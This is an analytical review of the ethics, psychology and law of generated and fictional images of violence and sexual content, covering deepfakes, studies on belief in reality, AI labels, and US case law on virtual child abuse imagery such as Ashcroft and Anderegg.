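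Some philosophers accept that virtual murder is wrong. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* defends this view without claiming that violent games damage players' character or behaviour. A serious drawback of the view is that it implies an enormous number of people do wrong by playing ordinary shooting games. The paper also distinguishes representations that simulate an act from those that don't. Its argument doesn't easily apply to pictures, because a reader who looks at the novel's illustration isn't pretending to bomb anyone.

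*How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020) also gives reason to treat pictures more leniently than some games. It distinguishes a simulation's surface content from its form, meaning the structural features that affect what the experience is like, and singles out simulations that produce "virtually real" experiences. A murder simulated in an immersive headset might produce such an experience, but a still picture on a phone doesn't come close to doing so, whatever it shows.

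Of these replies, Ali's seems the most useful for judging images, combined with the accounts based on attitude and social meaning. Whether a picture is wrong depends less on its topic than on the response it invites and whom it demeans. Sexualised depictions of children are almost always objectionable on both grounds, while depictions of killing vary greatly.

### Invented scenes with real people in them

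If the novel's illustrator gives one of the bodies on the ward floor the face of a living nurse who never agreed to it, the bombing is still fictional, but now a real person can complain about the picture.

Carl Öhman tested complaints of this kind with a case designed to remove every ordinary harm, which Kirkpatrick (2026) retells in *Deepfakes at face value*. A person, A, puts pictures of herself online, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody but B can see the result. Öhman expects most people to say that B has still done something wrong. Yet most people also think there is normally nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about someone, even though a fantasy also draws on the person's appearance without asking her. Öhman calls this the *pervert's dilemma*. If the deepfake is wrong and the fantasy isn't,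 something other than A's distress or reputation must distinguish them.

He answers that the difference appears only when we look at the whole practice. B's secret video, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy, and no single video makes the practice harmful. But deepfake pornography as a practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, whereas both men and women have fantasies. Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and 99% of those used women's faces.

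Kirkpatrick agrees that Öhman's answer explains much of what is bad about deepfake pornography, but asks us to imagine that A is a rich, white, heterosexual man. He seems to have been wronged too, though nobody could say that the video contributes to the oppression of his group. Öhman's answer also allows the woman in the original case to object only as a member of a group that the practice degrades, and not because the video used her face.

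de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, puts that individual complaint at the centre. She starts by asking why we don't condemn films and video games, which also produce realistic falsehoods. In a film the camera records actors who are knowingly performing, and the story supplies the falsehood. Most game characters correspond to nobody. A deepfake, however, builds its fiction out of a real person's face or voice.

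De Ruiter doesn't think deepfakes are always wrong. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used them to disguise LGBT people who described their persecution, and they can restore a voice to someone who has lost theirs to illness. Whether a particular deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intends. Intention can matter even with full consent and a clear label. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign secretly commissions a labelled deepfake of him insulting a minority. He wants ethnic tension to win him votes, and the label lets him deny having said it.

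De Ruiter gives most weight to whether the person shown would object. She argues, partly from Kant, that putting someone in a scene she would refuse to appear in uses her merely as a means. But that would apply to many other kinds of mistreatment, so de Ruiter adds an idea from the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people are their bodies more than they have them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, and we recognise ourselves in them. One woman who found herself in a deepfake sex video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to manipulate their face or voice into realistic footage they would object to. The right doesn't let them control everything that others say or show about them.

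That right could still be too broad. In 2018 a widely shared deepfake, made as a warning about deepfakes, showed Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, then used a split screen to reveal the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. If Obama had objected to the video, de Ruiter's right would apparently have counted against it. The same could happen to other good satire, since powerful people often object to it.

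De Ruiter's account may also fail to cover Öhman's case. She says a deepfake would wrong the person shown even if nobody else saw it, but in Öhman's case A doesn't see it either. Kirkpatrick argues that nobody has interfered with A's social identity if the video never leaves B's computer. De Ruiter could reply, following Kant, that B still uses A as a means to his pleasure. But someone who only fantasizes about A arguably does the same, so this reply doesn't resolve the dilemma.

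### Consent and authority

Benn argues that making a sexual image of someone requires her consent, separately from any consent to sex. If a hidden camera films a couple having sex in a rented flat, they consented to the sex but not to the recording. Benn also argues that privacy can't be what makes a deepfake wrong. If the source photograph was public, it revealed nothing intimate, and neither does the finished picture, because the scene is made up.

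Benn writes that "fictions can wrong real people." She holds that an image can be *of* someone in two ways. It can look like the person, and it can derive from a photograph taken with that person in front of the camera. Resemblance alone may not be enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and argued that the ant hasn't depicted Churchill, since it has never seen him and doesn't intend to draw him. Deepfakes usually have both connections. Benn argues that editing a photograph doesn't break its link to the person, so turning a holiday snapshot into pornography requires consent just as taking a pornographic photograph does.

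She accepts that the link must break at some point. If one pixel of your photograph supplies the skin colour in a sexual image, you probably have no claim. Generated images are a difficult case because they draw a little on a vast number of photographs. If the link never breaks, everyone in the training data could object to any pornography the model produces. It seems more sensible to say that people's claims get stronger as the image gets closer to being a picture of them.

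Kirkpatrick's recent proposal is meant to explain how a video can wrong someone even if nobody will ever see it. Someone who walks through your house while you are out, touches nothing and leaves no trace has still wronged you, because you have the right to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick thinks we have a similar authority over the use of our faces and voices to generate new performances. To support this, he imagines that somebody restages a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame with a body double, then adds the actor's face by deepfake. The result is accurate and discloses nothing new, but Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, just as a creditor would wrong a debtor by forging her signature on a cheque for exactly the amount she owed him.

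This gives him an answer to Öhman. Unlike a fantasy, which stays in someone's head, a deepfake is an object in the world, made by processing data about another person. It also lets him permit many ordinary uses of images, such as showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting a celebrity in oils or drawing a crude cartoon of a politician. People who paint or draw interpret a person through their own skill, which he calls depiction, whereas a deepfake simulates her.

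On this view, an image's origin matters in itself. Few other arguments about images make this claim, and it conflicts with the neutrality that Fisher and colleagues recommend. Suppose an artist draws his neighbour in a pornographic scene so skilfully that the drawing passes for a photograph. By Kirkpatrick's distinction, he has only depicted her, while someone who made the same picture with an app has violated her authority. The neighbour is unlikely to think this difference important. Benn's account handles the case better because it can also cover a picture made without a photograph, if its maker meant people to recognise her.

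Kirkpatrick concedes that some people don't share the intuition that the secret deepfake is wrong, and that this leaves a stalemate. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom he criticises, think it is wrong to distribute such a video but aren't convinced that it is inherently wrong to make one and keep it to oneself. The disagreement hardly matters to anyone judging posted images, because those images are no longer secret.

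All of these accounts can explain how an image of an event that never took place can wrong a real person. Her complaint is that somebody took her face and put it in an invented scene. Rini and Cohen extend the concern to "frankenporn", which fuses parts of different women into a pliable character who can't consent to anything. A viewer may not recognise any one woman in it, but the material still came from women who had no say in its use.

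### Violence, sexual images and children

These arguments don't count against most violent fiction, because depicting an act is not the same as endorsing it. Benn points out that photographing war crimes is often permissible, although committing them is not. An invented picture of a war crime needs no more justification than a photograph of a real one. The ward in the novel may well invite grief or anger at whoever dropped the bomb. The arguments from attitude and social meaning count against a narrower group of pictures, such as one that presents the massacre of an ethnic minority as a joke.

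Showing a real person's face changes this. The nurse on the ward floor has a complaint against the illustrator even if every reader knows the picture is fiction, and a realistic picture of a named journalist's execution would be worse, since it might also work as a threat. But showing real people in violent scenes can't always require consent, or nobody could make a film about an assassination without the agreement of the victim's family. Having an actor play a dead president is familiar, while using the president's own face and voice is closer to what de Ruiter objects to. She would have the film-makers ask his next of kin.

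Whether a sexual image of a real adult is wrong depends mostly on whether that person consented. Neither a label saying that the picture is generated nor the fact that the person once posted an ordinary photograph of herself amounts to consent. The picture's explicitness matters less than one might expect. Benn's argument applies even to an innocent beach photograph if someone puts it on a pornographic site, because the new setting changes what the picture is for.

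Children can't give that consent, and Benn argues that no parent can give it for them. A sexual image made from a real child's photograph or likeness therefore always wrongs the child, even though the abuse it shows never happened. When the child is wholly invented, the case against the image has to rest on the attitude it serves, what it means for children as a group, and the risk that it encourages abuse. These reasons are less decisive than a real victim would be, which is one reason the criminal law on such images is contested. But there is very little to weigh against them, because a serious story about child abuse doesn't need a picture designed to arouse, whereas a war novel has to show killing. We also shouldn't be quick to assume that the child in a generated image is invented, because the model may have been trained on photographs of real children.

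## Do people respond differently to violence they believe is real?

People usually report weaker feelings about a violent picture when they think it is fake, but the difference is often modest, and some experiments find none. The best way to measure it is to show everyone the same picture but tell different people different things about where it came from. Any difference in their reactions then has to come from what they believe about it.

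### The same picture with a different story

In 2012, Kobach and Weaver tested whether people respond differently to violence they believe is real. They used gory photographs from a standard collection that psychologists use to provoke emotion. They presented the pictures either as real or, with a false Hollywood copyright notice, as fake, and asked people how negatively they felt about each one. *It matters what you see*, a review of research on graphic images (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), reports that people, especially men, felt less negatively about pictures they thought were fake. Women rated the pictures as equally negative in both cases.

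If the difference between men and women is real, an average over a mixed audience is misleading. A platform that dropped the warning screen from film gore because "people know it's fake" would be relying mostly on how men react. But the participants were a fairly small group of student volunteers, and differences between subgroups of small samples often don't show up in later studies. Holman and colleagues also point out that people can rate a picture very negatively without being distressed by it.

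*The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* (Seppänen, Toivanen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mendelson and Papacharissi (2007) also found stronger emotional responses to photographs labelled real. But self-reports can mislead, because someone who has just read that a picture comes from a film may give it a milder rating simply because that seems the sensible answer. Physical reactions are harder to adjust. In an early experiment the paper describes, Geen showed people videotaped fights labelled real or fictional, measured their blood pressure and skin conductance (which rises when people sweat), and found that the fights labelled real aroused them more.

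Mocaiber and colleagues had people work on a task while unpleasant pictures appeared as distractions. The participants had read beforehand that the pictures came either from films or from real life. Pictures described as real slowed them down more and produced a larger late positive potential, an electrical brain response that tends to be larger the more a picture matters to the viewer.

Brazilian researchers have since used a similar method with genuine photographs of mutilated bodies. Participants read that the pictures they are about to see come from a news report or show the work of a make-up artist. Each picture is presented as real to half the participants and as make-up to the other half. *Machine learning applied to fMRI patterns of brain activation* (Portugal, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) summarises the group's earlier results. The make-up story weakened the bodily and brain responses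 of people without a psychiatric diagnosis, but it didn't weaken the brain responses of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Being told that nobody was hurt may therefore be least helpful to people with PTSD, who most need that reassurance.

Their own study complicates that conclusion. They scanned 43 people who had been through a traumatic event, 20 of whom had PTSD, and trained a program to estimate each person's symptoms from the scans. The program worked with responses to the "news" pictures but not with responses to the "make-up" pictures, though the researchers had expected it to work with both. If patients differ from other people mainly in being unable to use the reassurance, their responses to the "make-up" pictures, which came with that reassurance, should have revealed their symptoms too. But the program may have failed with those pictures only because the study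 was too small.

Other experiments have found less of a difference. Sperduti and colleagues (2016) showed people YouTube videos described as either documentary or fiction. People reported stronger emotions for the videos described as documentary, but their skin conductance was the same. Goldstein (2009) presented film extracts as either factual or fictional and found no major difference. *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (Iosifyan and Wolfe, 2024) offers a good explanation for Goldstein's result, which is that all the extracts came from feature films, so even the people who thought the story was true knew they were watching actors.

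This suggests that beliefs about the event behind a film and beliefs about what the camera recorded have different effects. Goldstein changed the first, while Kobach and Weaver changed the second. The second may matter more. Viewers of a film "based on a true story" believe that somebody really died, but not that they are looking at the person who died. That would fit the intuition behind Walton's claim that we see people through photographs, even if the claim itself is wrong. But the experiments also used different materials and measured different emotions, so this explanation is only a guess. LaMarre and Landreville (2009) found that viewers felt less guilt after a feature film about the Rwandan genocide than after a documentary about it, but the two films differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

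Calling a picture fiction tells viewers that nobody was hurt, but it can also draw their attention to how the picture was made. *Cognitive framing modulates emotional processing through dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* cites a finding by Gerger, Leder and Kremer that people felt less intensely about highly aversive pictures when they believed the pictures were art. The art label doesn't imply that a death was staged, since a gallery can show a photograph of a real corpse, but it does invite people to attend to composition and technique. The story about the make-up artist can have the same effect, because people who believe it can attend to the skill of the latex work. Some of the relief that experimenters attribute to unreality may therefore come from thinking about technique instead of the violence.

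Iosifyan and Wolfe found that this relief can carry over to new material. In four experiments, people looked at unpleasant images while imagining either that they were witnessing the scenes or that they were watching them in a film. Everyone then saw new unpleasant images or videos. Those who had imagined a film reported less intense negative emotions about the new material and less desire to reduce those emotions. Imagining a bystander at the scene also helped, but less. Because these participants only imagined that the scenes were fictional, the results show the effect of a detached attitude, which people can also take toward real footage.

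In nearly all of these studies, researchers show people pictures that are real, or look real, and call them fake. Iosifyan and Wolfe chose realistic images because they reasoned that it is easier to pass off a realistic image as a film shot than the reverse. That choice is sensible, but it makes the experiments more like dismissing a genuine photograph, such as the one of the Minab graves, than like believing a generated massacre posted as news. If the findings hold outside the laboratory, people who wrongly dismiss a picture of real suffering as AI-generated will also feel less about it.

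### Sympathy for a murderer

Believing that violence is fictional might change how people judge the person who commits it and how upset they feel. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* (Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 25 minutes of video from a real police interview. In the video, a detective shows Russell Williams, a senior officer in the Royal Canadian Air Force, more and more evidence until he confesses to murder. The researchers told some participants that the recording was genuine. They told others that it came from a web drama with improvised dialogue, and gave them a false list of actors and a director.

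Both groups found the video about equally upsetting and immersive. The group that thought it was real paid more attention and enjoyed it more, perhaps because a real interview seems slow to people who watch it as drama. The main difference was in how much people identified with Williams, meaning how much they took on his point of view and feelings. On a seven-point scale, those who believed he was a character averaged 3.36 and those who believed he was a real murderer averaged 2.87, a difference of a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. The groups hardly differed in their disgust and anger at Williams, their approval of what he had done, or their tendency to blame the murders on his character.

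So fiction seems to have let people identify more with a murderer without approving any more of murder. Thompson and colleagues call this a "fictive pass". As further support, they found that people who were more immersed in the video identified much more with Williams if they believed it was fiction. This relationship was weak among people who thought the video was real, perhaps because they held back from identifying with him.

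The evidence for the pass is fairly thin. Of the 79 people told that the video was drama, 37 suspected it was real, and the main analysis left them out. That is understandable, but it loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who believe a false cast list may differ from people who don't. The study also made about twenty comparisons between the remaining groups of 44 and 42. The difference in identification had a p-value of 0.039, and with twenty comparisons, about one result that strong is expected by chance. The only video showed two men talking in a bare room, so we can learn something from it about sympathy for a violent man, but very little about watching violence.

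An earlier experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite used short written stories. People judged harmful acts more leniently if the story was fictional, but not "impure" acts, the kind that provoke disgust. This resembles the gamer's dilemma, where people accept virtual murder but not virtual child abuse. The experiment doesn't justify this pattern, because disgust could be a response to something wrong with the fiction or simply an emotion that people still feel when they know a story is fictional. It suggests that people's tolerance of an image they are sure is invented depends on what the image shows.

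### Does it matter that a machine made the picture?

Unlike a film still, a generated picture of violence involves no actors. We don't know whether this makes the violence easier or harder to look at. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of showing people generated pictures of killing and injury and telling half of them that the pictures are photographs. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of image.

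*Real Is the New Sexy* (Marini et al., 2024) used 60 pictures of models in underwear. In one study, people reported more sexual arousal from the pictures they took for photographs than from those they took for AI-generated ones. In the other, the researchers told people which pictures were photographs and which were AI-generated, and the result was the same. The second study is more informative, since people in the first may have decided that a picture was real because it aroused them. Both are weak evidence about violence, because viewers might have reasons to care that an attractive stranger exists which don't apply when they look at a corpse.

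Behnke and colleagues (2026) found, with 2,470 participants, that generated pictures evoked emotion about as well as photographs did. This is by far the larger study, and it doesn't contradict Marini's, because it looked at how a picture was made while Marini's looked at what people believed about its origin. Together they suggest that a realistic generated image moves people less than a photograph only if they know or suspect it was generated.

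An experiment with faces hints that the effect of that suspicion may depend on the emotion. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs, describing some as authentic and others as AI-generated. People's early emotional response to a smile largely disappeared when they thought it was AI-generated, but their response to angry faces didn't change. This makes some intuitive sense, because a smile means little if nobody is smiling, while it may be safer to react to a threat before checking whether it is real. If people respond to violent images as they do to angry faces, an AI label would do little to reduce the initial shock, though an angry face is very different from a mutilated body.

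Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people 240 portraits, half of them generated and half photographs, to separate the effect of a face's real origin from that of its stated origin. A third of the portraits were labelled "Made with AI", a third were labelled "Made by a human", and the rest had no label. The researchers recorded brain activity and eye movements. Generated and real faces produced the same brain responses. When a generated face had a label, people's eyes made slightly more stops on it, and shorter ones. Brain responses linked to noticing and re-evaluating a picture seemed to grow a little when there was a label or when the label was wrong, but the uncertainty ranges for both effects included zero. The late positive potential, which shrank in Mocaiber's experiment when people thought the pictures came from films, didn't change.

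The experiment can't support the researchers' conclusion that labels inform people's judgment without playing on their emotions. The portraits gave people little to feel strongly about. The labels were also assigned without regard to the truth, so half of them were false, and people had little reason to believe them. The generated faces were selected to look generated to most viewers, so participants could often have spotted a false label. A label that people trust might affect them quite differently if it were on a picture of a massacre and they couldn't tell whether the picture was real.

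### Distress after real attacks

Laboratory experiments last about an hour, and the mutilation pictures in the Brazilian studies appear for only a quarter of a second. People who follow a terrorist attack on their phones may watch footage for hours every day. To find out how this affects them, researchers have surveyed large numbers of people after attacks.

After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. The more hours a day people had spent on coverage of the bombing in the following week, the more symptoms of acute stress they reported. Six or more hours a day predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the bombing. People who had more often seen bloody images had more post-traumatic symptoms, more fear of terrorism and more trouble functioning six months later, even after the researchers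 adjusted for total hours of coverage.

The figures from Israel after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 are higher. In *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of 2,536 Jewish adults seven to eight weeks after the attack. They excluded anyone who had been forced to evacuate, had been injured, or had an immediate family member killed, injured or abducted. Of the remaining 2,341, about 23% gave answers indicating probable PTSD. The rate was 7.7% among people who had watched no news and no gory videos in the first week, and 31.7% among those who had watched more than eight hours of news a day and at least five gory videos.

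People who watched more also differed in other ways, and the researchers adjusted for several of these, including age, sex, religiosity and socioeconomic status. After adjustment, each step up the scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with 26% higher odds of probable PTSD (margin of error 8% to 47%), and each step up the scale for time spent on news was associated with 10% higher odds. The videos were easy to come across because the attackers had filmed themselves with body cameras and spread the recordings online. Among people who used the messaging app Telegram for news, 88% had seen gory videos.

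None of this proves that the footage caused the distress. Frightened people look for news, and Holman and colleagues describe a cycle in which distress after one attack predicts heavier viewing after the next. In another of their surveys, Americans who had chosen to watch at least part of a video of the Islamic State group beheading a journalist in 2014 were more afraid of future terrorism and more likely to have experienced violence in their own lives. People who feel close to the victims also tend to watch more and suffer more. After the 2016 shooting at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando, gay and Hispanic respondents reported higher levels of acute stress, and heavier viewing accounted for only part of the difference.

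Yamin and colleagues had unusually good evidence on this problem from a separate group who had worn smartwatches and answered daily questions since long before the attack. In the week before October 7, those who later showed signs of PTSD were already more stressed than the others (an average of 2.67 against 2.29 on a five-point scale). They also slept worse and walked less. Some of them may therefore have developed symptoms whatever they watched. In the main survey, people reported their viewing from memory two months later, at the same time as their symptoms, and someone who can't stop picturing a video may remember watching more of them than they did. The survey also used a screening questionnaire rather than a clinical diagnosis, and people filled it in after their country had been at war for weeks.

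The association is unlikely to come entirely from anxious people watching more. In several of their studies, the American researchers had records of participants' mental health from before the attack, and the association remained after they adjusted for these records. It also appeared among people with no earlier problems. The footage probably does some harm, though probably less than the raw percentages suggest.

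These surveys also can't show how much of the distress came from the blood and how much from knowing that it was real. All the attacks were real, everyone knew it, and no comparison group watched as many hours of equally bloody fiction. Better statistics couldn't make up for that missing group. People also learn from news footage that somebody is trying to kill people like them, so an Israeli who saw the videos might have been nearly as frightened by a written report. A generated video of an attack would presumably frighten her as much if it convinced her equally well, but this is an inference from the experiments on belief, and the surveys provide no evidence either way.

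The long tradition of research on media violence probably can't fill the gap. *When it's not fake* (2010), a doctoral dissertation at Washington State University, observed that most research on media effects deals with entertainment or with mainstream programmes such as the news. Holman and colleagues doubt that results from the experiments, most of which use video games, apply to real footage, because a player knows that the violence is there to entertain. A player who finds it too much can remind herself that it isn't real or think about how well the designers made it, but somebody watching a recorded murder can't do either. Equally, the surveys of real attacks don't show that war films or generated illustrations cause post-traumatic symptoms, so a platform that cited the Boston figures to justify hiding either would be misusing the figures.

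People sometimes react physically to something they know is pretend as strongly as they would if it were real. Seppänen and colleagues had 39 students, nearly all of them trainee teachers, experience mild social rejection, such as interruptions and bored looks, once in what seemed a real interview and once in improvisation exercises that they knew were pretend. Facial muscle activity and one measure of brain activity changed about equally in both. Skin conductance was higher in the pretend version, though people might sweat more when they are improvising. Being interrupted is hardly comparable to seeing a massacre, and these students took part in the scene, whereas a viewer only watches.

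### What an AI label changes

Labels are the usual way to change what viewers believe about a generated image. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues tested two kinds in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Process labels describe how the content was made, and harm labels warn that it may mislead. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change how likely people said they were to engage with a post.

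The effect on belief is welcome for the generated hospital ward that someone posts as news (version D), but less so for the picture built from survivors' testimony (version F). A process label on that picture is accurate, but if people treat "made with AI" as a reason to doubt the claim as well as the picture, they will also doubt the survivors. A more careful label could also mention the testimony, but it would be hard to fit in the corner of a phone screen.

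When only some disputed content carries a warning, people also find the items without one more credible, according to studies summarised by Mitrevska and colleagues. Explaining the labelling policy to people doesn't remove this "implied truth effect". If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels most generated pictures of a war will make the ones it misses somewhat more credible. The missed pictures may be the more dangerous ones, since someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to avoid the label.

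Wrongly dismissing real images as fake may also do harm. Jakesch and colleagues showed readers identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people, and attributed them to either a person or an AI. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Airbnb profiles differ from war photographs, but wartime social media feeds also mix real and generated content, so a false claim that a picture is AI-generated may do more damage there than it would have when generated pictures were rare.

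A deepfake can influence people even when they believe a warning that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with a total of 673 people. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read an explicit warning that the video was fake. They then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most of those who had read the warning still relied on the confession, including people who said they believed the warning.

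It is hard to be sure why participants still relied on the video. They may have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to, since it was the main evidence they had, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. But retouched portraits can similarly make viewers feel worse about themselves despite a disclaimer. Viewers know that the picture is altered and still feel that it shows how a person can look. Both results fit Rini's point that a deepfake can be effective even if people don't believe it. If a generated video showed a named soldier shooting a prisoner, some people might accept that it was fake and still think worse of him.

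## Where does the law require a real event or a real victim?

Courts in the United States have most often required a real victim for a ban on an image, because the First Amendment protects pictures as speech unless they fall within a few narrow exceptions. British and European laws, and some newer American ones, depend more on whether a picture looks real or whose face it shows.

### A child in front of the camera

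Obscenity is one of the American exceptions. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The test doesn't depend on how the work was made, so a drawing can be obscene just as a film can.

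*New York v. Ferber* (1982) created another exception. Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, sold an undercover officer two films showing the sexual exploitation of young boys. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscenity but convicted him under a New York law against promoting sexual performances by children under 16, which didn't require the films to be obscene. The state's highest court thought this made the law too broad, but the Supreme Court disagreed and held that states may ban such material whether or not it is obscene.

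The Court's main reasons were that making the films required abusing a child, circulating them added to the child's injury, and selling them gave people a motive to make more. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, points out that the obscenity test takes none of this into account. A journalist's photograph of a soldier sexually abusing a child in a war zone might have serious value, and so not be obscene, but it would still record the abuse of a child.

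The New York law applied only when a real child was involved, but it also covered simulated sexual acts. The Court suggested that a film that needed such a scene could use an adult who looked younger.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended the exception to people who merely keep such pictures at home, although it had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a man could keep obscene films in his own house. The justices distinguished the cases by the purpose of each law. Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children.

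### The virtual child

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the law, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck that part down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in the Court's opinion that the material in *Ferber* was the record of a crime, whereas the new law also banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

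The ban also made no exception for serious work. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* lists Kennedy's examples, which included a picture in a psychology manual and the films *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic*. A law based only on appearance treats a film still as if the events it shows had happened to the actors.

Kennedy also rejected the government's other arguments. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. He replied that they could use cartoons or candy too, and that the state can't ban material for adults because someone might show it to a child. The government argued that the images encourage paedophiles, but he found that it had shown only a remote connection between the images and actual abuse. It also argued that prosecutors would find it increasingly hard to prove that a picture showed a real child. Kennedy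 answered that the state can't ban lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to punish.

He also rejected the argument that virtual images support the market for real ones. He reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer image would do. This is the weakest of his replies, because it assumes that people film abuse mainly to sell it. People who film abuse they would commit anyway have no reason to switch to computer images.

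Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", so that the ban covers a computer image only if an ordinary person would conclude that it showed an actual minor. The Act excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from this clause, and it gave defendants a defence if they could prove that nobody had used a real child to make the image. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how the new wording differs meaningfully from the old, and she found no court opinion on whether it is constitutional. She thinks there is none because, until recently, virtual images weren't realistic enough for the clause to matter.

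The Act also created a separate offence for obscene pictures of minors, which applies to drawings as well as photographs and doesn't require the child to exist. Prosecutors had seldom used it by the end of 2023, when Pfefferkorn counted 138 federal decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing the main child pornography statute.

A third change made it a crime to offer or request material as real child pornography, even if the picture is fake or doesn't exist. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008), while noting that people may trade in simulated material "so long as it is offered and sought as such". A seller who describes a picture as a recording of a real child therefore commits a crime, though he might not have if he had described the same file honestly.

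### Anderegg and generated images

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government concedes that the charged images don't depict any actual child and can't be linked to one. Prosecutors charged him under the obscenity offence with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. A district judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court affirmed on August 25, 2026.

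Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) gives in full the court's reasoning, which depends on a gap between Stanley and Osborne. Stanley protects keeping obscene material at home. Osborne removes that protection for pictures of real children, in order to protect the children. Anderegg's pictures showed no real child, so the government needed another reason to remove the protection. It offered arguments that Kennedy had rejected in 2002: that such images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real recordings and hamper investigators.

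The government also argued that Anderegg's case involved interstate commerce because his computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the film reels in Stanley almost certainly had too. They also rejected the view that Stanley covers only obscene pictures of adults, because its holding depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

The ruling leaves the other charges against Anderegg in place, so in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the government can still prosecute people for making obscene generated images of children or sending them to others. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that the obscenity law couldn't apply to Seaton because the anime images he had received showed no real children. The two decisions are compatible because Seaton's conviction on that count was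 for receiving the images, not for keeping them at home.

The Seventh Circuit judges said they had misgivings about applying Ashcroft, a 2002 decision, to current technology, but they could not overrule the Supreme Court. Lyons (2026) has since argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that generating images at this scale at least warrants reconsidering the reasons behind Ashcroft. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the Supreme Court to clarify both obscenity law and the law on virtual images.

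### What has changed since 2002

In 2002 Kennedy could assume that an artist or animator made a virtual image without using a child. That is less clear with a generative model. Two of the three Anderegg judges wrote separately that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. They noted that if developers or users want real recordings to train on, generated images might increase the demand for real ones, the concern in Osborne. The government hadn't raised the point, so the court couldn't decide it.

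Pfefferkorn thinks the government may already ban a generated image if the model's training data included actual abuse imagery. The argument is strong for models that offenders have retrained on pictures of known victims, because each new picture exploits a particular child's recorded abuse again. She says there is some evidence that offenders have retrained models this way. The argument is weaker for a general model trained on a few hundred such pictures among a vast number of others, because they may have almost no influence on any one output. It doesn't cover a model whose only training pictures of children were ordinary family photographs, since taking those wasn't a crime. Prosecutors would also have to prove what a model was trained on, which they may be unable to do from a picture on someone's phone.

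Images that use a real person's likeness fit more easily into existing law. *Ashcroft* left standing a separate federal ban on images altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexual conduct. Kennedy observed that these "morphed" images affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to the films in *Ferber*. The Appellate Court of Maryland applied similar reasoning to generated deepfakes in *Brasse v. State* (2025). It held that images indistinguishable from an actual, identifiable child expose that child to reputational and emotional harm, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect such images.

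*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) reports that some states ban any use of a real child's image in pornography, while others ban only images that involved physical abuse. In June 2026, a jury convicted a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026). Prosecutors relied on obscenity law for those images, which depicted real women but no real children.

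The argument that generated images hinder investigators has gained the most force since 2002. If police can't tell a generated child from a real one, they may spend weeks looking for a victim who doesn't exist instead of one who does. Offenders can also disguise recordings of real abuse to look generated. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas both warned in 2002 that technology might one day make the ban on real recordings impossible to enforce, and the concurring judges in *Anderegg* wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have already reached that point.

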